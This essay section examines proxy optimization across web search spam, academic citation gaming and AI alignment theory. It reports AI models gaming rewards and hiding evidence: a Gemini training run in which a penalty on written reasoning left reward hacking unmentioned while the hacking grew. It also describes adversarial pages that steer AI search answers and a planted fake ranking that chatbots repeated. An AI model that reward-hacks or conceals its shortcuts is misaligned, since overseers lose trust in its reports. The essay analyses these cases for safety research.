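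The best-known attempt to measure the problem is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues. They followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked for affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader then buys something, and for signs of search optimization and simple, repetitive text. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more optimization, more affiliate links and signs of poorer writing.

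This is the pattern Marinos described, in the part of the web where it is most profitable. The study can't show whether results have declined since 2010, because the researchers had no earlier results to compare with. They also didn't ask people whether the pages were useful, and an excellent review can contain affiliate links. During the year they studied, Google's updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, though mostly for a short time, and its results improved somewhat in this respect. Text quality gradually declined on all three search engines. The evidence fits a continuing contest between search engines and spammers better than the downward spiral described in the essay.

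Some of what users dislike may also not come from publishers gaming a proxy. In 2019 emails that the government presented at the antitrust trial, Ben Gomes, then head of Google's search division, worried that his team was "getting too close to the money", meaning the advertising business (quoted in Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse*). The emails show pressure on the search team, but not that it made the results worse.

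The court's findings about advertisers are firmer. In 2024 it found that Google had charged more for text adverts in search than a competitive market would allow, and had made the product worse. Advertisers got less information about the searches that triggered their adverts and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, according to the passages in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. These adverts ran on Google's own pages, not on content farms, but the findings bear on the third of Marinos's proxies. An advertiser who finds keywords a poor guide to good customers would normally refine them or go elsewhere. Google's market power made both harder without any involvement from spammers.

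### AI-written pages and AI answers

Language models have cut the cost of a passable article from Demand's $15 to almost nothing. In the February 2025 call, Kim said that people still complained most about page quality and that AI was making it worse.

Google had rewritten its rules in March 2024. It now prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or software write them. The rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Marinos had thought might be impossible to infer. Google later said that this and related changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it did not publish enough for others to check the figure.

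In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimated that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones among new articles in November 2024, and that their share then levelled off at about half. Among articles that ranked in Google's results, it classed only 14% as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and people write content-farm articles too, but the difference suggests that most AI-written articles were not reaching searchers through Google.

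AI answers give manipulators a new target. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr wrote web pages designed to make a model recommend one product and disparage its rivals. The method worked on Bing's and Perplexity's AI search services. Each seller gains by using it, whatever the others do, but when all of them use it, the answers become worse for everyone, including the sellers.

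An attack can also be simple. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. Hardly anyone had written about the subject, so the systems had little else to draw on. Manipulating the answers to a popular question with thousands of established pages would have been much harder.

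## Whether the argument extends to institutions and AI

Near the end of his essay, Marinos listed other cases of optimization by proxy: employers who judge applicants by their university, companies that pay sales bonuses, funding bodies that allocate money by publication statistics, and readers who treat a high karma score on LessWrong (earned when other users vote for one's posts and comments) as a sign of authority. He listed them in one sentence without evidence, and some fit his argument better than others.

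A university's name is fairly hard to fake. One commenter coined the term "spam worker" for somebody who games the system at a prestigious university and graduates no smarter. Another objected that Oxford and Cambridge are much harder to get into than less selective universities and give their graduates useful contacts. An employer who wants able, well-connected staff may therefore choose reasonably well by the name, even if the teaching added nothing. A sales bonus is easier to exploit, because the salesperson controls much of what the company counts and can, for example, offer unprofitable discounts to close a deal before the end of the month. People who comment often and agreeably earn more karma, but little money depends on it.

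The commenters also asked whether flattering one's boss is a kind of spam. Marinos suggested that it might not be, because the boss may want a successful business mainly for the status and confidence it brings. In that case the flatterer supplies those directly, while the honest employee who works for the company's success pursues a proxy. This makes the argument harder to extend to institutions, because an institution's official goal may not be what the people running it want.

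### Counting papers

Academic publishing shows the problem more clearly. A university wants to hire people who do important research and understand it, but a specialist has to read a lot to judge this, so committees often count papers and citations instead. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), a blog post by a computer scientist who has chaired a department, repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." Fortnow has seen a large increase in papers from students and young professors, and many of these papers contain just enough for a conference to accept them.

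Italy offers a rough test of whether such incentives change behaviour. From 2011, new national rules made academic careers there depend partly on citation statistics. In *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019), Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich compared the share of each G10 country's citations that came from its own researchers between 2000 and 2016. In the years after the new rules, Italy's share rose in a way the others' did not. They thought the most likely explanation was that Italian researchers were citing themselves and trading citations with colleagues, much as owners of link farms trade links. National totals can't show why anyone cited a particular paper, but the timing makes an innocent explanation less likely.

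Language models have since made papers, including good ones, much easier to produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it significantly easier to produce papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contained 1,665.

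These figures measure how many papers are written, which doesn't establish gaming, since researchers who use AI openly and carefully also write more. The papers also differ from link farms because a correct proof of an important theorem is valuable whoever or whatever found it. AI has mainly weakened a proof's value as evidence that the people who signed it understand it. A conference can still find good theorems by reading submissions, but it needs other evidence that a speaker can answer questions, and a department needs other evidence when hiring.

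For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, tells reviewers who the authors are and publishes every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the organisers expect them to disclose how. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled in a year to 60,000. ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author, or one for an author who has never published at a major conference in the field.

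The limits reduce volume but don't test understanding. The video is meant to test it, but it is another proxy, and it works only if explaining a proof is much harder for somebody who doesn't understand it. An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question. STOC's organisers call the rules experiments, and their first decisions are due in February 2027.

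A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar for hiring, and Fortnow quotes the proposal with cautious approval. Committees would consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for instance by asking them to explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Such an explanation is better evidence than a video because the committee can ask questions. The limit also removes the reward for writing a fourth paper, at least with committees that follow it.

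Something close to this already exists in Europe. According to Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, German and Dutch research funders judge candidates on a few papers. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on did the same, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. The obvious drawback is that reading papers takes up the committee's time. As chair, Fortnow asked each candidate for a single paper and was still not sure that it always got read. Fortnow also expects authors to word their AI disclosures more carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use those disclosures to judge people.

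Marinos's argument extends fairly well to universities, and so does his preference for human judgement over a central score. A department has time to read three papers by each person on a shortlist, whereas Google could not do anything comparable for billions of pages.

### The paperclip argument

Extending the argument to AI is more ambitious. Marinos counted Google, the advertisers, the people who made web pages and the people who searched for them as at least four groups that supervised Google's ranking algorithm. Most of these groups disliked the result, but it persisted because their incentives were entangled. He wrote that this drove home the message of Friendly AI, but he did not state the last step of the argument, which is presumably that if so many people struggle to correct a weak system that optimizes for slightly the wrong thing, they will find a powerful one much harder to correct.

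Of the four groups, however, only Google could change the algorithm, while the others could complain or go elsewhere. Google also earned a share of the advertising revenue from many of the poor pages, so it had less reason than searchers to dislike them. When it did act against content farms, it badly damaged the best known of them. The problem may therefore have persisted in 2010 as much because Google was reluctant to act as because it was unable to.

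Flint made a related objection in the comments, arguing that Google's bad effects come from limited computing power and faults in its design, which people can fix. The basic worry about a superintelligent AI is that people could neither outwit it nor modify it. Such an AI would also pursue a bad goal intelligently, unlike Google, if Google has goals at all.

Marinos conceded that Google could not be a full example of an unfriendly AI. He meant to show that a system under constant supervision can still cause unintended harm, and that people may not know how to prevent it while the existing incentives remain. This weaker claim is sound, and it would apply to AI companies whose profits depend on a system that needs correcting. But it concerns conflicts of interest among the supervisors, whereas Flint was asking about a system that resists its supervisors even when they agree.

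### Which side is the stronger optimizer

The two cases also differ in how strong the selecting system is. In search, the selector is weaker than the outsiders who deceive it. Making it more intelligent generally helps, because it can then recognise more of the fakes, and a ranking algorithm far more intelligent than PageRank would probably have done the web less harm. A paperclip maximizer is a strong optimizer that can go wrong without an adversary, and making it more intelligent makes matters worse. The example of Google therefore doesn't support extending the argument from weak systems to strong ones.

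The comparison works better if the AI takes the place of the site owners, although Marinos did not put it this way. Developers train a model by rewarding it for scoring well on some measure, often a crude one. A capable model can find ways to score well that the developers did not foresee, as site owners did with PageRank. The main difference is that site owners knew what they were doing, while training reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the model has any aim of its own. With the AI in this role, greater capability does make the problem worse, as the argument requires.

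Two later writers came closer to it, though neither cites his essay. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that the incentives in many social systems approximate what people want and produce good results until the systems become powerful. For example, when the internet was weaker, a site could hold people's attention only by being good, but sites can now hold it by being addictive. He thought growing populations and better communication were strengthening such processes throughout society, but called himself "extremely unconfident" in all of this. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blog Slate Star Codex for many of the ideas.

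In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a strong version of Goodhart's law, under which optimizing a proxy effectively enough makes results on the real goal worse, often much worse than if nobody had optimized at all. He compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. His examples included schools that teach to the test, cash bonuses for scientific papers and a paperclip factory run by an AI.

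Sohl-Dickstein also described an exception. He fitted models of different sizes to the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters (adjustable numbers) could not fit the points exactly but followed them smoothly, and one with 10 fitted them exactly but varied wildly between them. A model with 10,000 fitted them exactly and stayed smooth. More capability can therefore cure overfitting as well as cause it, although he thought it a terrible idea to blindly make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

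### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Theorists have tried to state exactly when a strong optimizer with an incomplete goal does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by a list of attributes, all of which people value. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. People give an AI a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the AI changes the world to score as high as possible on that goal.

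Their first result is that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes.

Their second result gives two conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough. Harm then follows whichever attributes people include in the goal, as long as they leave at least one out and never revise the goal.

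An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's analysis of this model, makes the result easier to see. Suppose that people care only about happiness, x, and beauty, y, that the value of the world is x + y, and that resources allow only combinations with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0, the best possible world has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If both started at 3, the world's total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

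If beauty can fall to −10 in this example, the AI will push it all the way down, because this frees enough resources to raise happiness by another 0.07. The total is then about −5.7, and it would be lower still if beauty could fall further. In this model, the damage comes from an optimizer that accepts any trade that improves its objective, however much the trade lowers the total.

Neth thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions don't identify the real cause. If the world in the original example starts with both attributes at 2, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25 even though the first condition holds, because the floor on beauty limits the damage. The condition also excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, yet proxies plainly can fail under such measures.

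Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible world has at least one attribute missing from the proxy that is above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy cannot produce a best world. Under Actual Balance, some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

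This second condition is easy to accept for a paperclip maximizer, whose goal omits human life, but it is less obvious for ordinary institutions. A department that maximizes its number of papers would eventually reduce their significance to the minimum, but real departments stop well short of that. The results describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. They also leave out strategic interaction, so they don't directly support Marinos's account of search. They do support the claim about powerful optimizers, although Google was a poor example for it.

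The model also shows two ways people might avoid the harm. One is to build an AI that leaves everything outside its goal unchanged, which is hard when nobody can list everything. The other is to keep revising the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the AI does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or stop them from revising its goal. Google's ranking comes much closer to this than a paperclip maximizer would, since engineers can change the algorithm whenever they like, which is essentially Flint's objection.

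Neth replies that choosing the right revision requires measuring the things the proxy was needed to stand in for. A more modest approach is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse. This requires knowing only which way things are changing, but even that can be hard to tell.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

A training run at Google shows how optimization can damage the evidence that people would use to decide when to stop. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

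*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, so anyone tracking only the words would have thought hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

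This case is much closer to Marinos's pattern than the paperclip maximizer is. The written reasoning was useful evidence of hacking as long as the model's score did not depend on it, just as links were useful evidence of quality before rankings depended on them. There was no outside adversary, and the figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything.

Flint could fairly say that people remained in control, since Google found the problem and can remedy it simply by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But the researchers could measure the silent hacks only because they could also recognise them from the solutions. That check would fail if a model's hacks were too subtle for people to spot in its solutions.
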